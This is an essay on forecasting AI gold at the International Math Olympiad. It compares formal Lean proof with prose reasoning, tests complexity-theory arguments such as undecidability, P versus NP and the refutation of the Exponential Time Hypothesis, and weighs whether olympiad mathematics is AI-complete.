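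A marker of this kind takes more work to run than an answer check and is easier to fool. Suppose it accepts every correct proof but also 5% of the faulty ones. If half of a model's proofs are correct, about 95% of the accepted proofs will be correct. On a problem so hard that only 1% of its proofs are correct, the figure is about 17%, so most of the proofs the model learns from are wrong. Lean doesn't have this problem, which is a large part of why specialists trusted the formal approach.

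OpenAI has published few details of its 2025 method. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that Alexander Wei, who led the work, said it relied on general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation during the exam. In the thread quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Wei stressed that olympiad proofs run to several pages and are hard to verify. Wei also said that, on four successive tests, top human solvers need about 0.1 minutes per problem for school word problems, one minute and ten minutes for two harder sets, and 100 minutes for the IMO. That is a thousandfold increase in the length of reasoning a model has to sustain.

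Wei's colleague Jerry Tworek said that OpenAI's model had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). According to Google DeepMind's July 2025 announcement, its model explored several solutions in parallel and combined them before answering, and its reinforcement learning included data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. Neither company has published enough for outsiders to tell how much each ingredient contributed.

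### Combining the routes

The two approaches have complementary strengths, as Joseph Myers explained in November 2024 in the forum thread *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, which Rute (2024) had started. Lean lets a system check its own work reliably, while prose offers far more training material over a wider range of mathematics. Myers did not want a thousand-page AI solution to a famous problem to depend on a system that invents a plausible but false step once in 500 pages. Rute added that with a formal check, a system can also stop searching once a solution passes. Without one, developers often generate many solutions and take the most common answer, which is inefficient.

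AlphaProof already partly combined informal and formal reasoning: Gemini translated its training problems, generated candidate answers and wrote variations of problems. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes systems that combine the two more closely. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 trains on informal and formal reasoning together. ProofNet++ translates a language model's reasoning into a formal proof, checks it with a proof assistant, and returns any errors to the model for correction.

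Magenta, which writes a solution in prose and then in Lean, used a similar approach on the IMO 2026 problems, but combining the two wasn't necessary for a top score that year. Claude Opus 5 solved all six problems in prose alone, and AxiomProver solved them in Lean. It was therefore reasonable to expect in 2019 that formal methods could win gold, but a mistake to think that no other methods could.

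Checking may matter more as proofs get longer. In 2026 OpenAI tested a model on First Proof, a set of research problems, while the model was still being trained. OpenAI researcher James Lee wrote in *First Proof submissions* that the aim was a model that could think for many hours and remain confident in its conclusions. The model solved two problems at first and, by the team's estimate, at least three more as training continued.

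### Why the Grand Challenge assumed formal proof

When Daniel Selsam and others announced the IMO Grand Challenge in September 2019, no method looked likely to win. Kevin Buzzard recalled in the IMO Grand Challenge thread that he had laughed when the idea came up that April. Rute (2019), in *AI*, asked what kind of AI the organizers had in mind, and Selsam replied that it wasn't at all clear which existing approach, if any, could win.

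A year later, Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* described a plan. Mathematicians would write detailed Lean proofs of past problems, and the team would extract the strategies that made the proofs work. An AI would then search through combinations of these strategies, much as a chess program searches through moves. Buzzard hoped that a computer might find a brilliant idea by trying thousands and rejecting the rest. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expected that the AI would "probably get a zero" if it competed that year.

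Solving problems in prose looked harder than solving them in a formal language. Shin (2020), in *Non-F2F format*, divided the prose task into three parts: translating the problem into a formal language, solving it there, and translating the proof back. On this view, a system that works in prose has to do everything a formal system does, plus the two translations. Selsam replied that winning gold without using formal proof internally would be amazing, but "I don't know anybody who thinks this is plausible". Another participant said that pure AI couldn't yet do long division.

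The weak point in this reasoning was Shin's division. He assumed that a machine could only do mathematics in a formal language, with prose used only for input and output. The models that won gold in 2025 did not translate between the two. In the same thread, Mario Carneiro, who helped build Lean's mathematical library, pointed out that there was much more mathematics in prose than in all formal libraries combined. He gave this as a reason to work on translation, but it was also a reason to favor a system that could learn from the prose directly.

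*The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge* (Rute, May 2021) still described a pure natural-language solution as something that would happen "miraculously". Selsam bet that the committee would count such a solution as winning the challenge. After one was achieved, Buzzard read the rules less generously than Selsam had.

### Selsam's reversal

In January 2023, Jason Rute recalled in Lacker's thread that Selsam had said he would resign if anyone achieved the natural-language version, because he thought it was so hard. Rute attributed the remark to a blog post from around 2019. Selsam replied the next day and didn't dispute it, but wrote, "I think formal is now the underdog".

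Asked whether there had been a breakthrough, Selsam said that the lack of one was the whole point. The latest models were the same as those of a few years earlier, which could not write coherent sentences, only bigger. His argument had three steps:

1. Larger models reliably have lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text: if it gives each actual next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10.
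2. Lower perplexity reliably brings better abilities.
3. Developers still had plenty of computing power and data to use, as well as many easy improvements to their algorithms.

Selsam also argued that few people had a strong reason to do the hard work the formal route needed. He expected informal systems to "ride the scaling wave" and eventually solve the IMO as a side effect, though he agreed that models at the time were nowhere near that level. The mathematician Johan Commelin had just written that ChatGPT's fluent nonsense strengthened his belief that only a formal check could make a computer's proof trustworthy. Six months later an IMO coordinator tried ChatGPT on problem 1 of 2023, and it couldn't even guess the answer.

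Selsam correctly predicted the outcome thirty months before it happened. Tworek's remark that OpenAI had done little olympiad-specific work also fits the idea of a side effect. But besides lower perplexity, the 2025 models relied on reinforcement learning and long reasoning during the exam, which Selsam's argument covers only under "algorithmic" improvements. In July 2023, the researcher Zhangir Azerbayev came closer to the actual method in the same thread. OpenAI had trained a model to check solutions step by step, and Azerbayev suggested training on more mathematical text and using the checker for reinforcement learning.

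The incentives turned out differently than Selsam expected. Google DeepMind invested heavily in the formal route, and its language model did most of the tedious translation. Better language models therefore helped both routes, and the formal one still progressed, though more slowly.

The argument also lacked a date. A curve relating model size to perplexity doesn't show what perplexity is low enough for an olympiad proof. Bolton Bailey asked Selsam for his median estimate of the year the challenge would be solved, but Selsam didn't answer in the thread.

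### Carneiro's objection about cost

Carneiro replied that the extrapolation had a limit. Only large companies could run the biggest models, and if the models kept growing, they would become national-scale projects. At some point, nobody would spend that much on "some silly problem" in mathematics. Showing that it was possible wouldn't keep the money coming, and models were growing much faster than computing was getting cheaper. He also disliked the idea of a few companies controlling the tools. Siddhartha Gadgil, a mathematician, compared large models to power plants, since few companies generate electricity but almost everyone uses it.

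The strongest part of Carneiro's objection was about who could do the training. Large companies produced both gold-medal models in 2025. The formal route has the same problem, since Hubert and colleagues think AlphaProof's training is probably beyond most academic groups.

Carneiro's economic argument failed because the companies weren't paying just to solve olympiad problems. Wei said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* that mathematics was a good place to test general methods because people can agree on whether a proof is correct. His colleague Sheryl Hsu said that everything in the project also had to be useful for building better models. Once a company has trained a model for other purposes, running it on an olympiad exam costs very little more. By July 2026, the best run of DeepSeek V4 Flash had reached a gold-medal score for twelve cents.

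Carneiro's objection about cost was a weaker challenge to Selsam's forecast than it first appears. The price of running a model affects when schools or small research groups can use it, but the first gold medal needed only one organization willing to pay. Carneiro was mostly concerned with general access, and wrote that the question wasn't really whether the feat was possible.

### A claim that can be scored

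Rute said his confidence that the first computer solutions to the challenge would be formal fell from 99% to 80% after Minerva, a 2022 Google language model that solved mathematics problems in prose.

This change is much larger than it looks, because the odds in favor of formal proof fell from 99:1 to 4:1, a factor of about 25. By Bayes' rule, Rute was treating Minerva's success as about 25 times more likely if prose would win than if Lean would. He said he was still unsure whether fluent nonsense was a fundamental property of language models or something developers could fix without formal proof.

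If the event being forecast is a gold-medal score, it was first achieved with solutions written in prose. Rute's earlier forecast gave that outcome 1%, and his revised one gave it 20%. The revision was clearly an improvement, even though it still put 80% on the wrong route. One miss is little evidence of whether that 80% was sensible.

The wording is still somewhat ambiguous. The Grand Challenge's rules required Lean, so a strict reader could say that only a formal solution would count. If the forecast was about winning any medal, AlphaProof's silver-level score in 2024 would make it correct. Rute evidently meant a gold medal by any method, since he was discussing whether the assumption behind the rules was true.

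### Allowing for more than one route

The evidence for prose was mixed after Rute's revision. In July 2024 formal methods came within a point of gold, and a forecaster could easily have concluded that Selsam had changed his mind too soon. That winter, new general reasoning models repeatedly raised the top score in the second AIMO progress competition, which asked for numerical answers to 50 problems. The top score rose from 10 to 18 in November, apparently because of a model called QwQ, and from 25 to 27 in January, after the release of DeepSeek-R1. Rute had predicted the January jump.

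Even so, the formal route seemed to be ahead shortly before the 2025 contest. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that Google DeepMind's systems had solved four IMO problems, while general language models had solved two out of six on the US olympiad. The outcome also surprised people on the winning side. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalled that a colleague asked him in his first week at OpenAI when a model would win IMO gold, and that he thought it "really unlikely in 2025".

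A forecaster who can't tell which route will succeed first can give each its own probability and combine them. Suppose that in January 2023 a forecaster gave the formal route a 20% chance of gold at each IMO, if it had not already succeeded. If the formal route was four times as likely as the natural-language route to come first, as Rute thought, the natural-language route should get about 5%. The chance that both fail in a given year is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the chance that they do so three times in a row is 0.76³, or 44%. That leaves a 56% chance of gold by July 2025.

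| Chance that formal proof comes first | Yearly chance for prose | Gold by either route within three contests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2% | 49% |
| 80% | 5% | 56% |
| 50% | 20% | 74% |

A forecast based only on the formal route would have given 49% in every row. The error is negligible if the forecaster is right to be 99% sure of that route, but the forecast is 25 points too low if prose is just as likely to succeed first.

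The table treats the routes as independent, but both benefited from better language models and more computing power, so if one was late, the other probably would be too. This lowers the chance that at least one succeeds, though never below the chance of the more promising route. The table also omits methods that nobody had thought of yet, which would raise the chance. In 2019 neither route existed in the form that later succeeded, and a forecaster should have kept some probability for an unknown method.

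The resolution criteria determine which routes a forecast should include. All of them count if the question is about gold "by any AI", but only systems that use Lean count if it is about the Grand Challenge as written.

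## Testing the argument from the limits of computation

Comparing the formal and natural-language routes makes sense only if at least one can succeed. An old argument from logic and computer science suggests that neither could help much, because finding proofs is hard for a computer whatever method it uses. If the argument applied to the olympiad, forecasters should have predicted a much later date for the first gold medal.

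Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, give an updated version. Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo are philosophers who work on logic and computation, and they build on a 1974 address by the computer scientist Michael Rabin. Their argument has three premises:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics. The right measure of its difficulty is how hard it is for a computer to decide, for any given statement, whether the statement follows from a fixed set of axioms.
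2. For a wide range of the axiom systems that mathematicians use, this decision problem is extremely hard.
3. If a problem is that hard, no computer that people can build will settle arbitrary cases of it in practice.

They conclude that AI will not make open questions much easier to settle. The argument doesn't cover calculating, checking proofs or suggesting conjectures, where they expect computers to become increasingly useful.

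### No program can decide every statement

The main support for the claim that automated olympiad mathematics is extremely hard is a result from 1936, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Logicians call such a problem undecidable.

The result follows from Turing's theorem that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a program could decide whether any given statement has a proof. To find out whether some program P stops, we could write "P stops" as a statement about numbers and ask whether it has a proof. If P stops, the record of its run is a proof. If P never stops, there is no proof, provided that the axioms don't prove false statements of this kind. The answer would therefore show whether P stops, for any P, which contradicts Turing's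 theorem.

A computer can still search for a proof by going through all strings of symbols in order of length and checking whether each one is a proof of the statement. The search will eventually find a proof if one exists. Otherwise it never ends, and the user can't tell whether to keep waiting.

Restricting the subject doesn't always help. A program can decide every statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. But Rabin and Michael Fischer proved that for every large enough n, any such program needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statement of length n, where c is a fixed positive number. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸.

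### Gödel's question about short proofs

Nobody can use a proof that is too long to write down, so a more practical question is whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always answer this by trying every string up to that length, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n. Nobody knows how much faster a cleverer method could be.

In a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel (1956) asked how fast φ(n) grows, where φ(n) is the number of steps the best possible machine needs, for the hardest statement, to decide whether there is a proof of length n. He reasoned that if φ(n) grew only in proportion to n or n², a machine could do all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. People could choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about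 the problem. Gödel considered such slow growth quite possible. The letter came to light around 1989, and Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, writes that its question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP.

Computer scientists now call this bounded question NP-complete. It is in NP because a computer can check a proposed proof quickly, and it is complete because every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. In Fortnow's Facebook example, if the statement "some 300 users are all friends with each other" is true, a list of their names is a short proof, so a fast method for finding short proofs would also find the group. A method that is fast for every statement exists if and only if P = NP.

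### Whether the argument applies to the olympiad

Dean and Naibo wrote about open research questions, so anyone who uses their argument in an olympiad forecast is extending it. Undecidability is irrelevant to olympiad problems because the jury chooses problems with known solutions. Every problem therefore has a proof, and even the blind search through all strings would eventually find it, so only the search time matters.

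NP-completeness concerns how the worst-case running time grows as proofs get longer, and it sets no limit for a fixed set of problems. A program that already contained proofs of this year's six problems could print them in a second. Nobody can write that program before seeing the problems, but complexity theory doesn't measure that difficulty.

Olympiad problems are also far from the worst case, because the jury wants problems that a strong student can solve in a few hours. A problem that is hard in general can have a large family of easy cases. 3-SAT, a version of SAT, is NP-complete. Its formulas are lists of conditions such as "x or y or not z", each with three parts, at least one of which must be true. But if each condition has only two parts, the problem is easy. "x or y" means that if x is false, y must be true, so a program can choose a value for x and follow the chain of consequences.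 If both values lead to a contradiction, the formula has no solution. If one doesn't, the program can keep that value and its consequences and move on to the remaining variables.

Dean and Naibo raise this objection themselves, granting that the questions mathematicians choose to study could be easier or harder than arbitrary statements. Nobody knows which is true of research problems, but the selection of olympiad problems clearly favors those with short proofs that people can find.

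Another problem with the extended argument is that the limits may apply to students too. Dean and Naibo believe that settling open questions is hard for computers for essentially the same reason that it is hard for people. If they are right, the limits don't prevent some students from getting full marks, and the argument gives no reason to expect them to prevent a machine from doing so.

Geometry shows that worst-case bounds can mislead forecasters. Plane geometry translates into a theory of the real numbers that a program can decide, but the time this takes grows at least exponentially in the worst case. Even so, Wu's method had been proving geometry theorems since the late 1970s, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem at the 2024 olympiad. Dean and Naibo say in a later blog post, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, that the bound keeps its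 significance in light of AlphaGeometry, but a forecaster who relied on it would have expected programs to solve such problems much later.

### Dean and Naibo's reply to AI successes

Dean and Naibo examined three open questions that people had settled with the help of computers.

- In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP settled the Robbins problem, which asks whether three particular axioms are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of logic. A mathematician had already reduced the problem to a simpler one. The successful run took eight days and produced a derivation of 13 lines.
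- In 2016 a SAT solver settled a question about coloring whole numbers with two colors so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same color. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The formula for 7,825 had 3,745 variables, so there were about 10¹¹²⁷ ways to assign true and false to them. The resulting proof took up more than 200 terabytes.
- In 2024 a system called FunSearch used a language model to rewrite short programs that construct cap sets, which are sets of points with no three evenly spaced in a line. In eight dimensions, with three possible values for each coordinate, it raised the record from 496 points to 512 after about 2.5 million rounds.

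They replied that all three successes came from brute force: a program generated candidates and tested them, without using the mathematical content of the problem. Each statement also amounts to "there is an object with this property", and a program can check the property, so a search will find an example if there is one. Many famous conjectures don't have this form. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One counterexample would refute it, but no number of examples can prove it. The Riemann hypothesis can also be stated as a claim about every number. They therefore expected the influence of such methods on mathematics to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

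This was a reasonable description of the three cases, and Dean and Naibo also made clear what would count against their argument. They wrote in the blog post that, as far as they knew, no machine had settled a significant question of the "for every number" form, but that "tomorrow's newspaper" could report a solution to a problem as important as the Millennium Prize Problems.

Quanta Magazine's 2026 article *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, which the 2024 paper had used as an example of a hard open question. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and that question has the form that was supposed to be out of reach of brute force.

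The remaining defense is that any successful search for a proof could count as brute force, because "This statement has a proof" is itself a claim that an object exists. Dean and Naibo mention this possibility. But that description fits every theorem ever proved, so it can't separate the questions that machines will settle from the ones they won't. It also stretches the meaning of "brute force". FunSearch needed 2.5 million rounds to search more than 10¹⁹⁷⁵ sets of points, so its success depended on skipping nearly all of them. The theorems about the limits of computation don't limit how well a program can do that on the problems people care about. A logician who commented on the blog post accepted the limits but pointed out that people looking for an idea also do a kind of brute-force search, and saw no particular reason why AI wouldn't eventually match them.

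A weaker version of the conclusion still holds. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reported that OpenAI's October release solved 372 major open problems, under 10% of those the company had given its AI, so most open questions were still too hard for it. But nobody has traced those failures to a theorem about computation, and the next model may do better. Dean and Naibo call for a theory of "natural case complexity", which would give more weight to the statements that mathematicians are likely to ask about. A forecaster could use such a theory, but Dean and Naibo knew of no systematic attempt to develop one.

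### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

In October 2026, AI systems overturned one widely used assumption about the limits of computation. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. It holds that there is some c above zero for which every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explains that OpenAI's new algorithm needs only about

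2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c. Anthropic published a refutation of its own. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Both results have Lean proofs.

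The fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 when n is 65,536 and is still 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own settings that the algorithm tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions in the formula). No computer could store a larger input. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods that practical SAT solvers already use.

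Worst-case theory was therefore a poor guide to practice both before and after ETH was refuted. A solver handled a formula with 3,745 variables in 2016, before the refutation, and the algorithm that later refuted ETH is no help with formulas of that size.

The refutation removes the support for many results that assumed ETH. For example, ETH implied that no method of finding k mutual friends among n people could do fundamentally better than trying all the groups of k. That may still be true, as Fortnow notes, but ETH no longer supports it.

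The refutation doesn't settle P versus NP, because the new algorithm is much slower than any fixed power of n. The algorithm also doesn't speed up problems such as Traveling Salesman, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The refutation doesn't affect undecidability or Rabin and Fischer's bound, which are proved theorems, or Dean and Naibo's argument, which didn't depend on ETH.

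The refutation does weaken the case for treating long failure as evidence of a limit, because ETH had survived for 27 years before two companies published refutations within days of each other. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, Gasarch (2026) published a list, written two years earlier, of reasons to believe P ≠ NP. One was that many people had tried and failed to find a fast method for SAT. Gasarch had already remarked that this isn't mathematical evidence, and was more persuaded that P ≠ NP because a fast method for SAT would give one for every problem in NP.

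### How much weight to give these theorems

The theorems deserve no weight in a forecast of when AI will win gold at the IMO, because they would be equally true whether the first gold medal came in 2025 or in 2045.

Knowing the limits of computation well doesn't help with predicting dates either. In 2022 Fortnow, who has spent a career on these questions, wrote that AI was "a long way" from filling in the details of his informal proofs and verifying them. In the *Optiland* post, he admits he failed to imagine that AI would find the proofs themselves in less than five years. AI did so without anyone showing that P = NP. A fast method for finding every short proof would have been enough to automate much of mathematics, but it wasn't necessary.

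The theorems matter more when a question asks about every case. No program can correctly decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, so a forecaster should give such a program a probability of zero for any deadline. A program that quickly finds a proof whenever one of up to n symbols exists, however large n gets, is possible only if P = NP, so its probability can't be higher than the forecaster's probability that P = NP.

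The limits of computation also matter a little for single open problems, because some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof from the accepted axioms. If a forecaster thinks there is a 3% chance that a conjecture is one of these, their probability that anyone will settle it from those axioms can't be above 97%, however distant the deadline. Forecasts for olympiad problems need no such allowance, because the jury has seen a solution before the exam begins.

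## Testing the claim that olympiad mathematics is AI-complete

Theorems about computation gave no good reason to expect a long wait for the first gold medal, but a less formal argument did: perhaps only a machine with general intelligence could win one. Researchers call a task AI-complete if solving it would require, or yield, general human-level intelligence. If olympiad mathematics were AI-complete, anyone forecasting a gold medal would have to forecast general intelligence first.

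### Where the term came from

In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), Yampolskiy credits Fanya Montalvo with proposing the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s. The term copies "NP-complete", because some AI researchers suspected that their problems were linked in the way NP-complete problems are. Erik Mueller wrote in a 1987 thesis on daydreaming that whoever solved one problem in AI could solve all the others. The 1991 Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, also defined an AI-complete problem as one that is "just too hard", and gave as examples the problems of seeing as well as a person and understanding language as well as a person.

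Several researchers have tried to define AI-completeness precisely. In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who were working on the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, counted a problem as hard if no current program could solve it and the AI community agreed that it was hard. Yampolskiy objected that this makes difficulty a matter of majority opinion. Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, added a person to the usual mathematical model of a computer, which let them classify problems by how much of the work the human and the machine each do.

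Yampolskiy's own definition is closest to NP-completeness. He imagines a function that can answer any question that at least one human could answer. A problem is AI-complete if this function can solve it and a program can quickly translate every other problem the function can solve into it. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, meets both conditions because the judge may ask about anything. Chess fails the second condition because a starting position can hold very little information.

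Olympiad mathematics doesn't meet Yampolskiy's definition, for much the same reason. Nobody knows how to turn "Is this joke funny?" into a problem about triangles or whole numbers, so a perfect olympiad solver couldn't answer it. But the definition only covers what a finished solver could do, and a forecaster also needs to know what it would take to build one.

A definition from a mailing list is more useful for that. In *AI-completeness*, a thread on the Foundations of Mathematics list, Chow (2007) called a problem AI-complete if the methods that produce a solver for it could also produce a solver for any other problem that needs intelligence. Tic-tac-toe is not AI-complete, because writing a perfect player gives no clue how to build a machine that does original mathematics. Chow thought writing great novels and producing "first-rate, original mathematics" were both defensible candidates,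 though he expected more disagreement about the mathematics.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI, replied that the notion was worthwhile even though nobody had proved any problem AI-complete. McCarthy (2007) suggested one candidate, the task of deciding whether any given sentence of first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, is valid. No program can do this in every case, so Shipman (2007) answered that the task looked at least as hard as general intelligence, but could be equivalent to it only if human minds can compute things that computers can't.

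### Three claims under one name

People who call a task AI-complete may be making any of three claims. Here they are for an IMO gold medal.

| Claim | Evidence against it | Consequence for a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Winning gold requires general intelligence | A machine without general intelligence wins gold | Gold by a given date can't be more likely than general intelligence by that date |
| People could turn a gold-medal machine, or its methods, into a general intelligence | Capable teams try for years and fail | General intelligence should follow gold, but gold may come early |
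| The first machine to win gold will be a general one | A specialized program wins first | Progress in general models is the best guide to the date |

A single system that wins gold without general intelligence is enough to refute the claim that gold requires it. The claim that people could build such a system is much harder to refute, because somebody may always succeed next year, so anyone who makes it should add a deadline.

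"General" can also mean either able to do many kinds of tasks or able to do them at human level. A chatbot that can translate a letter and debug code is general in the first sense, but it may still be far below human level at many tasks. A prediction that the first winner will be general can therefore be right in one sense and wrong in the other.

### Szegedy's route from mathematics to general AI

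Christian Szegedy, then at Google, made the most detailed case for a link between mathematics and general intelligence. Szegedy (2020), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, argued for machines that learn to translate mathematical prose into a formal language, which he called autoformalization. Szegedy's 2019 draft of the paper predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within a decade, and that the best way to get there was to build a "super-human mathematician" first. The argument runs as follows:

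1. Anything that people can specify precisely is mathematics in a broad sense, whether it concerns a computer chip or a physical theory. Mathematical reasoning is therefore reasoning about anything formal.
2. A machine that can learn to reason in virtually any area of mathematics could probably learn any science, once somebody has stated that science precisely.
3. Such a machine needs examples from the whole of mathematics, but very little mathematics exists in formal languages. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took more than 20 person-years. The machine therefore has to learn from ordinary books and papers.
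4. Reading and proving help each other. A better prover can fill larger gaps in a textbook argument, and a better translator gives the prover more statements to practice on.

Szegedy expected the resulting system to serve as a reasoning component in other AI systems, alongside components for perception. He also expected it to write programs from instructions in ordinary language and prove them correct.

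The weak point is the condition that somebody has already stated the science precisely. Much of the work that requires intelligence comes before that, such as deciding which facts about a failing business matter.

Szegedy's argument also supports weaker conclusions about the olympiad than it seems to. He wrote that a system engineered for strong results in one area is not a general-purpose reasoner, and that the test is whether a machine can learn nearly any area it meets. He listed the diversity of mathematics among the reasons it might be much harder for a machine than go. The IMO draws on four areas at school level, so a gold medal would fall well short of his test.

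Google DeepMind later carried out part of this plan by using a version of Gemini, a general language model, to translate AlphaProof's training problems into Lean. Szegedy had hoped that autoformalization would show that machines could understand natural language in depth. But language models became good at language first, and that made the translation possible.

Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* quotes Szegedy's prediction that autoformalization could enable a "human level" reasoning engine in the next decade, and asks which humans he had in mind. The answer matters because in 2026 the median IMO contestant scored far below the best ones, and hardly any adult could match either. In a later interview, TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy said his aim was models that surpass human scientists in specialized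 domains, a narrower target than general reasoning.

### The $500 bet

In 2023 a forum user named Kelvin bet Michael Vassar $500 that an AI would win IMO gold by 2026. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, Kelvin reasoned that once machines could beat people at mathematics, "there won't be anything else fundamental where we're still better".

Kelvin divided reasoning into intuition, the quality of a first guess, and search, the amount by which further thought improves that guess. Language models could already learn good intuition from enough data. Their search was crude, because they usually wrote out one complete attempt, checked it and started from scratch if it failed. With better search, a model could improve by practicing on any task where a program can check the result. Mathematics and the real world both offer far more possible moves at each step than the game of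 go, so success in mathematics would be a sign that search could work outside games.

Kelvin also wrote down in advance what to conclude if no AI came close, which was that search was harder to use in such settings, that superintelligence was further away, and that progress depended more on better search algorithms than on larger models. Kelvin argued that people who disagreed should commit themselves in advance too, because otherwise they would not be surprised when the medal came and would not change their minds.

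Kelvin was right about the medal, with time to spare. But the terms covered only the medal, so the outcome doesn't show that Kelvin was right about what would follow.

Some commenters tried to estimate how far the olympiad is from research. One, who had experience of both, thought the olympiad was significantly easier but "not very far away" from productive scientific work. The hardest research problems take people roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as olympiad problems, and the commenter expected that 1,000 to 10,000 times more computation, with suitable training data, could take AI from a gold medal to transforming research and development. Another estimated that IMO problems take 100 times as long as ordinary school problems, typical research problems 10,000 times as long and the hardest 1,000,000 times as long.

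### Reasons to think the skill is narrow

The opposing case starts from the fact that a computer can check a proof. One of Kelvin's readers argued that AI could therefore master mathematics through practice alone, and that this would not indicate particularly high ability elsewhere. Another reader, a game designer, thought that, compared with designing an enjoyable game, contest mathematics would be much easier for a language model than it is for a person. Kelvin replied that judging a game is mostly common sense and reasoning, and that finding a good one is a matter of search. But a program can't use common sense to judge games a million times a day and be sure of the results, as it can when it checks proofs with Lean.

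Olympiad problems are also short. A former member of South Korea's team pointed out that the intended solution fits on a page and that contestants know a solution exists. The solution to a research problem can be any length, and the statement to be proved may be false. Chow noted in 2007 that the best candidates for AI-completeness, great novels and first-rate mathematics, take people years, while a game of go takes hours. An olympiad problem takes about an hour and a half, so it resembles go in this respect.

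A short task may still be AI-complete, though. Shipman suggested that a computer able to translate any English text into Chinese as well as a top human translator had probably achieved AI-completeness. Translating a text may take only a few hours, but it may also require knowledge of law, cooking or medieval poetry.

The olympiad does not require this, because its syllabus is narrow. Contestants need school mathematics and a collection of standard methods, and thousands of past problems are available for practice. One of Kelvin's readers guessed that someone who had studied every published olympiad problem would find that at least a couple of problems on each new paper needed little creativity. Kelvin agreed that this happens, but suspected that such problems still need a lot of reasoning once the solver has spotted the resemblance to past ones.

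These features make it plausible that a narrow machine could win, but a general model might still win first, since it can also learn from checkable answers and old problems.

### What happened with chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He guessed that a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry.

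Ernest Davis, who later bet Aaronson $100 against an AI winning IMO gold, returned to this passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. Kasparov won the match, but Davis considered the prediction thoroughly disproved, because Deep Blue could beat almost anyone yet couldn't answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had stepped back from the game, found the machine's weakness and exploited it, which Deep Blue could not do.

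That advantage lasted a year, until Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted telling students the year before that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He also noted that many people were now rushing to explain that the victory had no bearing on the future of AI.

Go then took over the role of chess. In 2007 Chow called the best go programs "hopelessly bad", and Shipman thought that if any existing game was AI-complete, it was go. Chow doubted this and conjectured that no two-player strategy game that people can follow is AI-complete. Progress in go has since supported his conjecture. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that could only play go, chess and shogi, reached a superhuman level at all three by playing against itself.

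Chess therefore shows that a task doesn't have to require general intelligence just because people use theirs to do it. Whether a solution to one task helps with others depends on the method used, which a forecaster can't tell from the task alone. Deep Blue's methods led to little outside chess. AlphaZero also mastered chess, but its combination of a neural network and tree search worked on other games, and AlphaProof later used a similar combination to prove theorems.

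### Testing the claims against the medals

The results contradict the claim that gold requires general intelligence. AlphaProof, which only works on Lean proofs, helped bring Google DeepMind within a point of gold in 2024. AxiomProver proved all six problems in Lean in 2026. AlphaProof needed Gemini to translate its training problems and guess answers, but Gemini in 2024 was far from human level at many tasks, so the combination still lacked general intelligence.

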